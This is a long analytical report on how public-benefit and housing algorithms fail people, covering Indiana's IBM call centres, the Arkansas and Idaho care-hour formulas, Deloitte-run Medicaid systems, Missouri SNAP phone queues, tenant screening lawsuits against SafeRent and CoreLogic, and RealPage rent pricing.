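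But to weigh those savings against the harm, an agency needs to know how often it is wrong, and it can't learn that from appeals. In Michigan, people had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and had not appealed another 62,784. Even if every appeal had succeeded, counting only successful appeals as errors would have given an error rate of about 7 percent. When the state reopened the cases that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70 percent of them.

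Missing replies cause a similar problem. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and its pilot figures evidently count them as ineligible. Some had surely moved abroad, but others may have missed the letter. HMRC may also have cleared some ineligible people, since it thinks that accepting confirmation by phone let some claimants through too easily. A fair count would require tracing a random sample of people who never replied and checking the evidence for a sample of those who were cleared.

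A useful count of errors would separate outcomes that agencies tend to combine. A person may owe nothing, owe less than the bill says, or have received too much through an honest mistake. Only someone who deliberately deceived the agency has committed fraud. The count would also include people who eventually got their money back, because they had to manage without it in the meantime. The agency should also check some claims that its software did not flag, to estimate how much fraud the software missed.

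Michigan has a good opportunity to check how often its benefit debts are wrong. It has resumed collecting $2.7 billion in alleged unemployment overpayments from 350,000 people, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan clawing back $2.7B from 350,000 people*. The director of the state's unemployment agency argues that the pause in collections had put federal funding at risk. It is unclear whether software produced these debts, but some arose because people did not supply proof of work or income. An auditor could choose 500 of those cases at random, help each person find the missing payslips, and count how many had been entitled to the money.

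## Lost benefits and care hours: what goes wrong inside the systems?

People can also lose benefits without being accused of wrongdoing. An office may misplace their payslips or fail to answer their calls. Software may underestimate how much care they need or apply a rule meant for other people. These failures need different fixes. The evidence is strongest for paperwork problems, because Indiana introduced a new system in a way that allows a fair comparison.

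### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children. Under the old system, a local caseworker met each family and helped with the forms. The governor, Mitch Daniels, blamed this system for errors, fraud and poor service. After the change, people applied online or by phone, about 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, and each case became a series of tasks in a computerised queue.

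Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that tens of thousands of calls then went unanswered, and people who did get through spoke to a different worker each time. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate and did not identify the mistake in the letters they sent. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her benefits after missing her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain.

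Indiana introduced the system in 59 of its 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing so badly, so families in the other 33 counties kept their caseworkers. Wu and Meyer used records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare the two groups of counties, excluding the two most populous counties.

The method compares changes in enrolment between counties rather than enrolment levels. Suppose enrolment grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a county that kept its caseworkers, and from 1,000 to 1,020 in a county that switched to IBM. The second county's enrolment has grown, but it is 15 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the first. The 2008 recession was pushing up claims everywhere, so a simple before-and-after count would have hidden much of the damage.

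| Programme | Enrolment gap after one year | Average gap over three years | Gap after six years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNAP | −15% | −10.1% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | None |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The programmes differed mainly in how often people had to prove that they still qualified. Families on TANF did so every six months and also had to report every change in income, while people on Medicaid usually recertified once a year. To rule out that TANF families were just worse at paperwork, Wu and Meyer followed people who had been receiving all three benefits before the switch. These people dealt with the same call centres for each programme. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 percent in TANF, where they faced the most checks, and by 4.2 percent in SNAP, but barely changed in Medicaid.

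The system also turned away different people at different stages. New SNAP recipients in the IBM counties had past incomes 8.9 percent lower than the comparison would predict, so the applicants who gave up or failed were relatively well off. But the people who left SNAP in those counties were also 7.9 percent poorer than expected, and were more likely to be disabled. This is probably because people with other options abandon a difficult application, while many long-term recipients struggle to answer a vague letter about a missing document. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville 2021) found something similar in San Francisco, where households that lost SNAP because of a late interview date were as needy as the average recipient, and a quarter of them stayed off it for more than a year.

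Indiana's SNAP overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people turned away probably didn't qualify. Wu and Meyer could not check this county by county, and they do not estimate how many of the missing recipients were eligible. But their main result is fairly robust. Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed no similar fall, and comparing the IBM counties with counties across the state border gave a similar estimate for SNAP. The Medicaid estimate is the weakest of the three because it stops being statistically significant once they allow for neighbouring counties having switched together.

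The IBM counties must have fallen behind because of how the state and IBM ran the process. Stricter rules cannot explain the gap, because Indiana kept control of its eligibility policy and of the final decisions, and the same policy applied in all 92 counties. Faulty predictions cannot explain it either, because nobody in this experiment received a risk score. But the move to call centres, the switch to scanned documents and the loss of a familiar caseworker all happened at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Indiana cancelled the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices.

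### How Arkansas and Idaho scored disabled people

Arkansas pays aides to help disabled and frail elderly people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to set the hours.

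A nurse still visited each person but now worked through 286 questions on a computer, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Many of the answers were scores. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people facing an assessment, explains that 0 generally meant independent, 3 limited assistance, 4 extensive assistance and 6 total dependence. The algorithm ran about 60 of the answers through a kind of flowchart to place the person in a tier, and each tier had a fixed number of care hours that the nurse could not change.

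When care hours are assigned by tier, a small change in score can cause a large loss of care. Suppose one tier provides 24 hours a week and the next provides 36, and a man qualifies for the higher tier only if he scores a 4 for help getting out of bed. If this year's nurse thinks his need is limited and enters a 3, he loses 12 hours a week even though his condition hasn't changed. A nurse with discretion who had the same doubt might have taken off only an hour or two. De Liban, who fought the cuts in court, found that a single point on some items could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. He also found an assessment that recorded no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

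The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports cuts for two of De Liban's clients. In February 2016, Ethel Jacobs's allowance fell from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32. Appeals put both cuts on hold, but other people's cuts took effect. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs in a later state lawsuit said they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, and described going without food and lying in soiled clothes. People who sue are likely to be among the worst affected, so 43 percent is a poor guide to the whole programme. Nearly half of participants lost hours, according to Tech Policy Press. The state said a substantial share gained hours, but De Liban's side complained that the state could not produce the data.

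Court proceedings also revealed mistakes in the software. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped develop the method, calculated Jacobs's tier himself and got a different result than the state's computer had. The state's vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had left about 19 percent of participants worse off, though he did not call it an error because New York used the same version. The vendor did accept blame for wrongly coding cerebral palsy, a second fault that produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours.

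Correcting both faults would not have restored everyone's care, because the size of the cuts was partly a budget decision. The algorithm estimated how much help each tier needed relative to the others, but the state chose how many hours each tier received. If Arkansas had set every tier's hours 30 percent higher, the same algorithm would have cut far fewer people's hours.

Arkansas argued that the nurses had been inconsistent and open to favouritism, and it had little freedom to return to relying on their judgment. When a state court blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the state had not properly announced the change, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state moved to a simpler system. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that the new system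 classified 30 percent of participants as ineligible for any care.

The Idaho spreadsheet formula behind the cuts that Richardson describes set a yearly budget in dollars. The federal court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* in the case shows how the software calculated the budget of a plaintiff called K.C. The software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further additions and subtractions for her other answers.

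A formula like this has no tiers, but every amount it sets depends on the data behind it. While building the tool, Idaho discarded most of its data as unreliable and used the rest. According to the ACLU, the court held the formula unconstitutional in 2016 because it produced arbitrary results for a large number of people, and ordered better data and regular testing and updates. Idaho agreed that year to develop a replacement. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state has still not introduced a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, in 2024 to speed up the process.

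The two states would have needed different tests. Arkansas could have found the diabetes and cerebral palsy faults by working out a few dozen cases by hand and comparing the answers with the computer's. That check would have found nothing wrong in Idaho, because the spreadsheet added up correctly. Idaho would have had to compare the budgets with what people's care actually cost.

### The right income under the wrong rule

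Medicaid has many categories of eligibility, each with its own limits. The software must identify the categories a person might fit, test her against each and choose the one with the fullest coverage. An error in the first step can lead to the wrong result even if the data are accurate and every later calculation is correct.

Suppose a disabled woman earns $3,000 a month in a state where the Medicaid income limit is $2,000. Medicaid counts only half of earnings for some disabled workers, so the software should compare $1,500 with the limit and approve her. If the software has no record of her disability, it compares the full $3,000 and refuses her. The refusal letter will show her correct income, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

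Something like this happened to Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare form of arthritis. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* reports that she applied in August 2025 through a programme for disabled people who work. The state replied that she was not disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, says the state already had enough information to show that she was disabled. Noon takes eight medicines a day and paid for them herself until the state reversed its decision in January.

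Michigan's system, called Bridges, also placed some disabled people in Plan First, which covers little beyond birth control and sexual health. A lobbyist for mental health providers complained to the state about this in September 2024. In January 2025, Deloitte, which runs Bridges, changed the software so that it had to check every other kind of cover before approving Plan First. This suggests that the checks had been in the wrong order, although Michigan says it did not make the change to correct system errors. Texas's system enrolled Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery, in a similar women's health programme. Texas admits that the enrolment was wrong but denies that she ever lost Medicaid, while her lawyer says she did.

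People who lost Medicaid in Tennessee sued in 2020, arguing that the state's Deloitte-built system "does not reliably test for eligibility" in several disability categories. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Tennessee had broken federal law and violated the Constitution. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, from KFF Health News, describes how one plaintiff, DiJuana Davis, lost her cover for a different reason. When the state and Deloitte moved records to the new system in 2019, they merged her family with another one, and the software filled in an address where she had never lived. She was uninsured for nearly two months, and the hospital cancelled two operations.

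At least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run such systems, under contracts worth at least $6 billion. The company says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". Kenneth Smith, a Deloitte executive, says the states own the systems and decide the policies, so "they're not Deloitte systems". Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem, and a Tennessee official called the plaintiffs' troubles one-off flaws that the state had fixed or was about to fix.

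Smith has a point about ownership, but a state that can't change its own software has limited control over it. Michigan's auditor found in 2010 that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run Bridges by itself. The state says it now can. Known faults can also last for years. A 2020 audit in Colorado found errors in 67 percent of the Medicaid letters it sampled, including one from December 2019 with a reply deadline of September 2011. The state renegotiated its contract and increased oversight, but a 2023 audit found problems in 90 percent of the letters.

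It is much less clear how often these systems put people in the wrong category. Kolosova's organisation hears of perhaps two or three refusals like Noon's a month, but most people who get such a letter would not know to call. Enrolment in Michigan's main disability category fell by 10 percent over about four years, which the state attributes partly to people moving into other categories. KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* cites GAO's finding that related system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people in Texas, including some new mothers. In Florida, a Deloitte manager testified that a "defect" may have deprived new mothers of the year of cover they were due under state law. Michigan could measure its problem cheaply by listing everyone with a disability on file whom it refused for excess income.

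### Missouri's phone queue

An applicant can have every document ready and still be denied benefits because nobody answers the phone. Under a federal waiver, Missouri sends each SNAP applicant a letter telling her to call for an interview instead of scheduling one, and it denies her application if she has not completed the interview within 30 days of applying. In the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell*, applicants described calling repeatedly without success, including one who called ten times in three days.

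*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analysed Missouri's call records from the case. Across four call centres, 54.5 percent of calls ended before a worker picked up. Nearly half of the state's SNAP denials were procedural. The judge ruled that Missouri violated due process by refusing people because its phone system had failed them, rather than on the merits of their applications. Daw and colleagues call this "emergent arbitrariness" because it came from too many callers meeting too few staff, not from a written rule, and there was no faulty score or wrong record to remove.

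Federal guidance for SNAP call centres mentions a standard staffing formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up will not call back. That may suit a shop, whose customers can buy elsewhere, but someone who needs food aid has to try again. In the model that Daw and colleagues built, a caller who hangs up may redial within hours, try again days later or give up. Callers who get through can also call again, first about a missing document and then, if they receive SNAP, at recertification.

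To illustrate the effect of redialling with a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 new applicants call each day and that three-quarters of the callers who hang up try again the next day. The table shows the numbers once they stop changing from day to day.

| Calls staff can answer each day | Calls received | Callers who hang up and redial | Callers who give up |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 2,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
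| 900 | 1,300 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the centre answers 600 calls a day, it receives more than twice as many calls as it has new applicants. If it answers 300 more a day, it receives 900 fewer, because far fewer people have to redial.

Recertification adds another loop. In the full model, the number of people who give up each day at an overloaded centre is

*n* − *es*,

where *n* is the number of new applicants, *s* is the number of calls that end in someone getting or renewing SNAP, and *e* is the share of recipients who leave the programme instead of calling again at their next recertification. If *n* is 600, *s* is 1,000 and *e* is 0.4, then 200 people give up each day. If the state recertified people half as often, more of them would leave SNAP for other reasons before their next interview came round. The value of *e* would rise to about 0.57, and only about 29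 people a day would give up, without any new staff.

At one Missouri centre with 52 staff, callers who got an answer had waited almost two hours on average. Erlang-A implies that the centre would need 125 staff to bring the average wait below a minute, while the new model implies 194. Redials can't fully explain the difference, because they should become less common as waits get shorter. At the current call length, 194 staff could answer about 4,800 calls a day, far more than the 2,900 or so the centre received. The new model must therefore include people who get through and later call back.

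For another centre, both methods give 58 staff. The biggest disagreement, where Erlang-A falls 85 percent short on one target, deserves little weight. That centre received only about 228 calls a day and had enough staff to answer more than 800, so a model of an overloaded centre fits it badly.

Missouri had 200 to 300 staff divided among several tasks, and estimated that it needed more than 400 on the phones alone to answer most calls within two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that to meet that target, the state would have to shorten the average call by 75 percent with no new staff, or by 50 percent with 50 more. Either cut would be difficult at centres where the average call takes 21 to 45 minutes, especially when the threat of a charge for payment errors gives caseworkers a reason to ask more questions.

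These figures are better for comparing options than for predicting results. The state's data did not record who redialled, so Daw and colleagues assumed how often and how soon callers tried again, testing a range of values. Their model also can't estimate an individual applicant's chance of getting through within 30 days.

### Medicaid work requirements

States are now adding a large new task to many of these systems. The 2025 tax and spending law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer, generally for 80 hours a month. KFF Health News reports that states are paying Deloitte, Accenture, Optum and other companies millions of dollars to update their software for the law. Projections suggest that the law will remove about 7.5 million people from Medicaid and 2.4 million from SNAP by 2034.

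The software will have to identify who is exempt from the requirement, look for evidence that the others are working, and ask for proof where it finds none. Disabled people are exempt from many of the new restrictions, but a system that had failed to register Noon's disability would have asked her for proof of work. Someone who delivers takeaways may be missing from the employment databases and have to send in her own records.

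Much will then depend on whether call centres can handle the extra calls. In a hypothetical state with 200,000 adults subject to the requirement, where databases settle 70 percent of cases, the other 60,000 adults must send proof at each six-monthly renewal. If half of them call once per renewal, the state will receive 60,000 extra calls a year, or about 240 each working day. Ten more staff could answer those calls at 22 minutes each. If the state doesn't hire them and its call centres are already full, many callers will hang up and redial, and people applying for SNAP may have to wait behind them.

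The main Medicaid changes generally take effect after the November 2026 midterm elections, so national enrolment figures cannot yet show their effects. Indiana's experience gives some idea of what to watch for. Medicaid enrolment fell by a smaller percentage there than SNAP or TANF enrolment, probably in part because recipients had to renew only once a year. From January 2027, adults covered by the Medicaid expansion will have to renew more often. The figures will also need to be followed for several years, because four years after Indiana abandoned IBM's system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it than in the others.

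## Housing: what do screening scores measure, and does rent software raise rents?

When an American state cuts off a family's benefits, it must give reasons and offer a hearing. A private landlord who turns down an applicant has far fewer obligations. If a screening report played a part, he must name the company that supplied it and tell her she can ask for a copy. He has usually rented the apartment to someone else by the time the copy arrives, so correcting a mistake rarely helps her get that apartment, though it may help with her next application.

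### How an application becomes a "decline"

The landlord sends the applicant's details to a screening company, which searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. Credit files usually include a Social Security number, which makes them fairly easy to match to the applicant. Court records seldom include one, and many eviction filings also lack a date of birth, so the company may have to match them using little more than a name and an old address.

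Some companies then reduce what they find to a score. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) in a case against SafeRent Solutions, a large screening company, describes how one of several proprietary models gives each applicant a three-digit score. The landlord tells SafeRent in advance which scores he will accept, so the same score can lead to approval in one building and rejection in another. The software compares the applicant's score with the landlord's choices and returns "approved", "approved with conditions" or "declined".

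The landlord sets the threshold but can't change the score. He can ignore the recommendation, though more than a third of the landlords in TechEquity's surveys had followed one without reviewing it.

### Strangers' records and old ones

Matching by name works worst for people with common names. *Access Denied* (Kirchner and Goldstein, 2020), an investigation of faulty background checks, reports that more than 12 million Latinos in the United States share 26 surnames. Suppose 10,000 people are called José García, with birthdays spread evenly over 60 years. A company that matches on name and year of birth will confuse each of them with about 167 others. Matching on the full date of birth reduces this to fewer than one other person, on average, but it is possible only if the court recorded the date.

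Some companies have matched applicants to records loosely even when they had better information. In 2018 RealPage, now better known for its rent-setting software, paid $3 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges. The commission said that the company's screening software had accepted criminal records with the same surname as the applicant and only a rough match on first name, middle name or date of birth.

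A record can also mislead when it belongs to the right person. If a tenant falls behind on rent, her landlord may file for eviction and drop the case when she pays. The filing stays in the court's index, and a screening company that buys the index in bulk may report the case without its outcome. If a judge later seals the case, the company may still have its older copy. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history.

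Old debts can mislead even when the records are accurate. A hospital bill left unpaid four years ago shows that someone couldn't pay a hospital then. It is weaker evidence of whether she pays her rent, which most people put ahead of other bills. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center, which helped bring the case against SafeRent, similarly objects in eWeek that the scores draw on data designed to predict whether people repay credit.

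### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The Guardian (2024) reported that SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the 443 needed to rent there, and that the management company told her it could not override the result. She and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in May 2022.

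Their main complaint was that the score didn't account for the voucher. Housing authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by Cohen Milstein, one of their law firms. On a $2,000 flat, the authority would pay about $1,460 whatever happened to the tenant's finances, and only $540 would depend on her. A score calculated as if she owed the full $2,000 overstates how much rent the landlord could lose, though a voucher doesn't protect him from the legal costs of an eviction.

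They also argued that using credit history lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants. According to Urban Institute figures cited by Cohen Milstein, the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. These are credit scores, so the gap in SafeRent's own scores could be larger or smaller.

According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent replied that it only supplied a report and that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead, partly because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied on the score alone. The two sides then settled, with SafeRent denying wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

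The judge approved the settlement in November 2024. It cost SafeRent up to $2.275 million, of which as much as $1.1 million could go to the lawyers. The rest had to cover administration, awards to the two named plaintiffs, and payments to other voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had rejected because of their scores.

The changes to SafeRent's product matter more than the money. For five years, SafeRent may not give a score or a recommendation to landlords who use its "affordable" model. Landlords who use its other models must certify that the applicant has no voucher before they see a score. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another body that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them.

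However, the agreement leaves a large gap because SafeRent may still send landlords the applicant's records and an ordinary credit score from another company, provided it names the source. That score doesn't take vouchers into account either. A landlord who used to reject anyone below 443 on SafeRent's scale can set a cut-off on the credit score instead, and many of the same people will probably fall below it. SafeRent also has no general duty to check whether an applicant has a voucher, so the protection depends on landlords certifying this truthfully. Since the changes had to begin within a year of the agreement, they will expire by about the spring of 2030.

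### The CoreLogic ruling

SafeRent, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, fought a longer case over criminal records. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that she could care for her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury. The building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software. The software returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him.

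The leasing staff did not tell Arroyo why WinnResidential had refused her son, Mikhail, and sent her to the screening company, CoreLogic, for the report, according to the trial ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). CoreLogic told her that she needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who was too badly injured to grant one. It later agreed to accept proof that a court had made her his conservator, but her copies did not show the court's seal. She did not learn until December 2016, from WinnResidential, that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge had been withdrawn by April 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after refusing him and ten days after a state civil rights hearing.

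*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what CoreLogic controlled and what landlords controlled. CrimSAFE sorts criminal records by type, but each landlord chooses which types count and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and up to seven for charges that did not lead to a conviction. CoreLogic's default settings let every user see the full record, but WinnResidential had hidden it from its leasing staff because it worried that their commissions would sway them. The report included an instruction for staff to verify that the record applied to the applicant, but leasing agents couldn't do this without seeing the record.

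In February 2026 the court ruled for CoreLogic. It held that housing discrimination law can apply to screening companies, but that a company is liable only if its conduct directly caused the refusal. In this case, WinnResidential had chosen the settings and made the decision. The court also overturned a small award against CoreLogic for withholding the file.

The reasoning fits the facts of the case, but it leaves applicants in an awkward position. When Arroyo complained to the state, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic argued in its defence that WinnResidential had made the decision. Arroyo got a settlement from WinnResidential, so the law gave her a remedy against the landlord. But a landlord can change only its own settings, while a screening company could stop offering any customer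 a 99-year search.

The ruling does not necessarily protect a company that sells scores. CrimSAFE filtered records by the landlord's own criteria, but SafeRent devised the formula that produced Louis's score of 324. The ruling binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont but not in Massachusetts, where Louis sued. Future plaintiffs will have less help from the federal government, which supported both lawsuits but now opposes claims based on disparate impact.

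### Do the scores predict missed rent?

Screening scores probably predict missed rent to some extent, since people with many unpaid bills are more likely to fall behind on the next one. There is little independent evidence of how well they predict it. TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells its own tenant score, has advertised it as 15 percent better than a typical credit score at identifying evictions among the lowest-scoring renters, but this is the company's own claim, and the credit score it uses for comparison is also imperfect.

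Screening scores are hard to test properly because landlords learn only how the tenants they accepted behaved. If a landlord rejects everyone who scores below 443, nobody finds out how many of those people would have paid their rent. The best way to find out would be to accept some low-scoring applicants at random and insure the landlord against losses.

The closest thing to a validation study is *Success in Housing* (Warren 2019), which tested whether criminal records predict failed tenancies. It followed about 10,500 households in Minnesota's non-profit affordable housing, whose landlords had accepted many people with convictions. Of 15 types of offence, 11 had no significant effect on whether a tenancy failed. The other four raised the chance of failure by 3 to 9 percentage points. The effect faded with time and was no longer significant after two years for misdemeanours or five years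 for felonies. Those figures make a 99-year search of criminal records hard to defend, although non-profit landlords may give struggling tenants more support than commercial ones do.

As with fraud checks, a screening score that works can still be wrong about most of the applicants it rejects. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 80 would stop paying rent. A score rejects half of those 80 and 15 percent of the 920 who would have paid, so 138 of the 178 applicants it rejects would have paid.

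| | Would stop paying | Would pay | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 40 | 138 | 178 |
| Accepted | 40 | 782 | 822 |

Screening reduces the share of the landlord's tenants who stop paying from 8 percent to just under 5, but 138 of the people he rejected, or 78 percent, would have paid. In a city with more applicants than flats, those mistakes cost him almost nothing, so he has little reason to pay for a more accurate score.

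Landlords could reduce such mistakes by reading the records behind a score. But in *Which Information Matters?* (Wonyoung So, 2022), landlords who were shown mock screening reports tended to rely on the overall score more than on the details. A tenant whose eviction case ended in her favour therefore gains little from having that outcome in the report if the score counts the case against her.

Landlords have a serious argument for screening. An eviction can take months, and someone who owns two flats may be unable to cover the mortgage while one brings in no rent. Without records, landlords may also rely on something worse. Gorzig and Rho (2022), in *The Effect of Renter Protection Policies on Rental Housing Discrimination*, emailed landlords as fictional renters before and after Minneapolis restricted the use of criminal, eviction and credit histories. Discrimination against Black and Somali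 American men increased there relative to neighbouring St Paul. The study measured email replies, not who got the flats, but it suggests that some landlords who lose access to an applicant's record will guess at it from his name.

This is a good argument for letting landlords see relevant, recent and accurate records, but a weaker one for using a score that leaves out an applicant's housing voucher.

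### How rent-setting software works

Landlords also use software to set rents. RealPage's products give them daily price recommendations for their empty flats. In a continuing antitrust lawsuit, states allege that property managers gave RealPage private data on their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). They also allege that RealPage used the pooled data to suggest prices, and used several strategies to get managers to accept the suggestions automatically.

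A simplified example shows why pooling worries competition lawyers. Two similar buildings have 100 flats each, all let at $1,500 a month.

| What the two landlords do | Flats let in the first building | Its monthly income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both charge $1,500 | 100 | $150,000 |
| Only the first charges $1,600 | 85 | $136,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 95 | $152,000 |

If two landlords own buildings across the street from each other, neither will raise the rent alone, because too many tenants would move to the other building. But if both follow advice from a program that has data on both buildings' rents, they can both raise the rent without speaking to each other, and earn more even with five flats empty in each building.

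The innocent explanation is that the software adjusts rents to demand better than managers do. A manager who updates rents once a year may charge too little when demand is strong and too much when it is weak, and a program would correct both errors. If so, each landlord would have reached the same price independently with a competent analyst.

### Does it raise rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024) is the most careful attempt to separate the two explanations. They first compared buildings that adopted pricing software with those that did not. Adopters raised rents and accepted more empty flats when the local economy was strong, but cut rents and filled more flats when it was weak. This partly supports RealPage's claim, reported by The Real Deal (2025), that its data historically pushed rents lower.

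Flexible pricing alone could produce this pattern, so the researchers built a model of renters' choices. They used it to calculate what landlords would charge if each maximised only his own profit, and what they would charge if those using the same software maximised their profits jointly. Actual rents were closer to the second calculation, which gave rents about $25 a month higher per flat, across roughly 4.2 million flats.

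The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) extended this work in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* and estimated a much higher figure, an average of $70 a month for flats priced by the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council was not a neutral party, because the Biden administration was suing RealPage at the time.

Both figures depend on assumptions about how readily renters would move to avoid an increase. If renters are less willing to move than assumed, a landlord acting alone could charge more than the model predicts, and ordinary pricing would look like coordination. The evidence suggests that the software raises rents somewhat, and $25 seems a safer estimate of the increase than $70.

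For a household living on $20,000 a year, an extra $25 a month would take 1.5 percent of its income. Many of the poorest renters would avoid the direct effect because they often rent from small landlords, and the software is most common in large, professionally managed complexes. They could still pay more if their landlords raise rents to match nearby complexes.

### RealPage in court

The federal government's case ended without a trial. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage paid no damages and admitted nothing. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and may not train its models on current leases, according to Multifamily Dive. ProPublica adds that the company will stop surveying the market for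 such data. RealPage also accepted a monitor. Its lawyer said the deal would "bless the legality" of its revised products (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The class covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate held for that whole period, renters would have overpaid by nearly $9 billion, and the settlements would return about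 4 percent of that before legal fees.

Several states are still suing RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made those claims pointless. Around the start of October, a court refused to dismiss the case that Illinois and eight other states are pursuing. They want an order against sharing private data. Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia have separate claims. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that they may seek fines and injunctions but can't recover money for residents whom the class action already covers. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District's jury trial. No court has yet held a trial on whether the software raised rents.

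### Ranking people for scarce homes

Housing agencies use scores to identify the homeless people in most need, whereas landlords use them to pick the safest tenants. For years the usual tool in the United States was the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about matters such as hospital visits, drug use and time in jail. A single adult could score from 0 to 17, and a score of 8 or more generally led to a recommendation for permanent housing with support services.

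People's answers to the questionnaire depend on what they will admit to a stranger and on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey et al., 2019) found that in communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State, white people tended to score higher than people of colour and were more likely to reach the level for supportive housing. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because needs may differ. But Black Americans are heavily overrepresented among homeless people, often because of poverty and exclusion from housing, and a questionnaire about illness and addiction can miss those causes. OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the tool, announced in 2020 that it would phase it out.

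A better questionnaire would change who gets a home without adding any homes. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work through the arithmetic of a strict ranking. People in the top groups are certain of a place, people in the bottom groups get nothing, and everyone in the group where the supply runs out has a chance of

(*B* − *a*) / *n*,

where *B* is the number of homes, *a* is the number of people ranked higher, and *n* is the size of the group.

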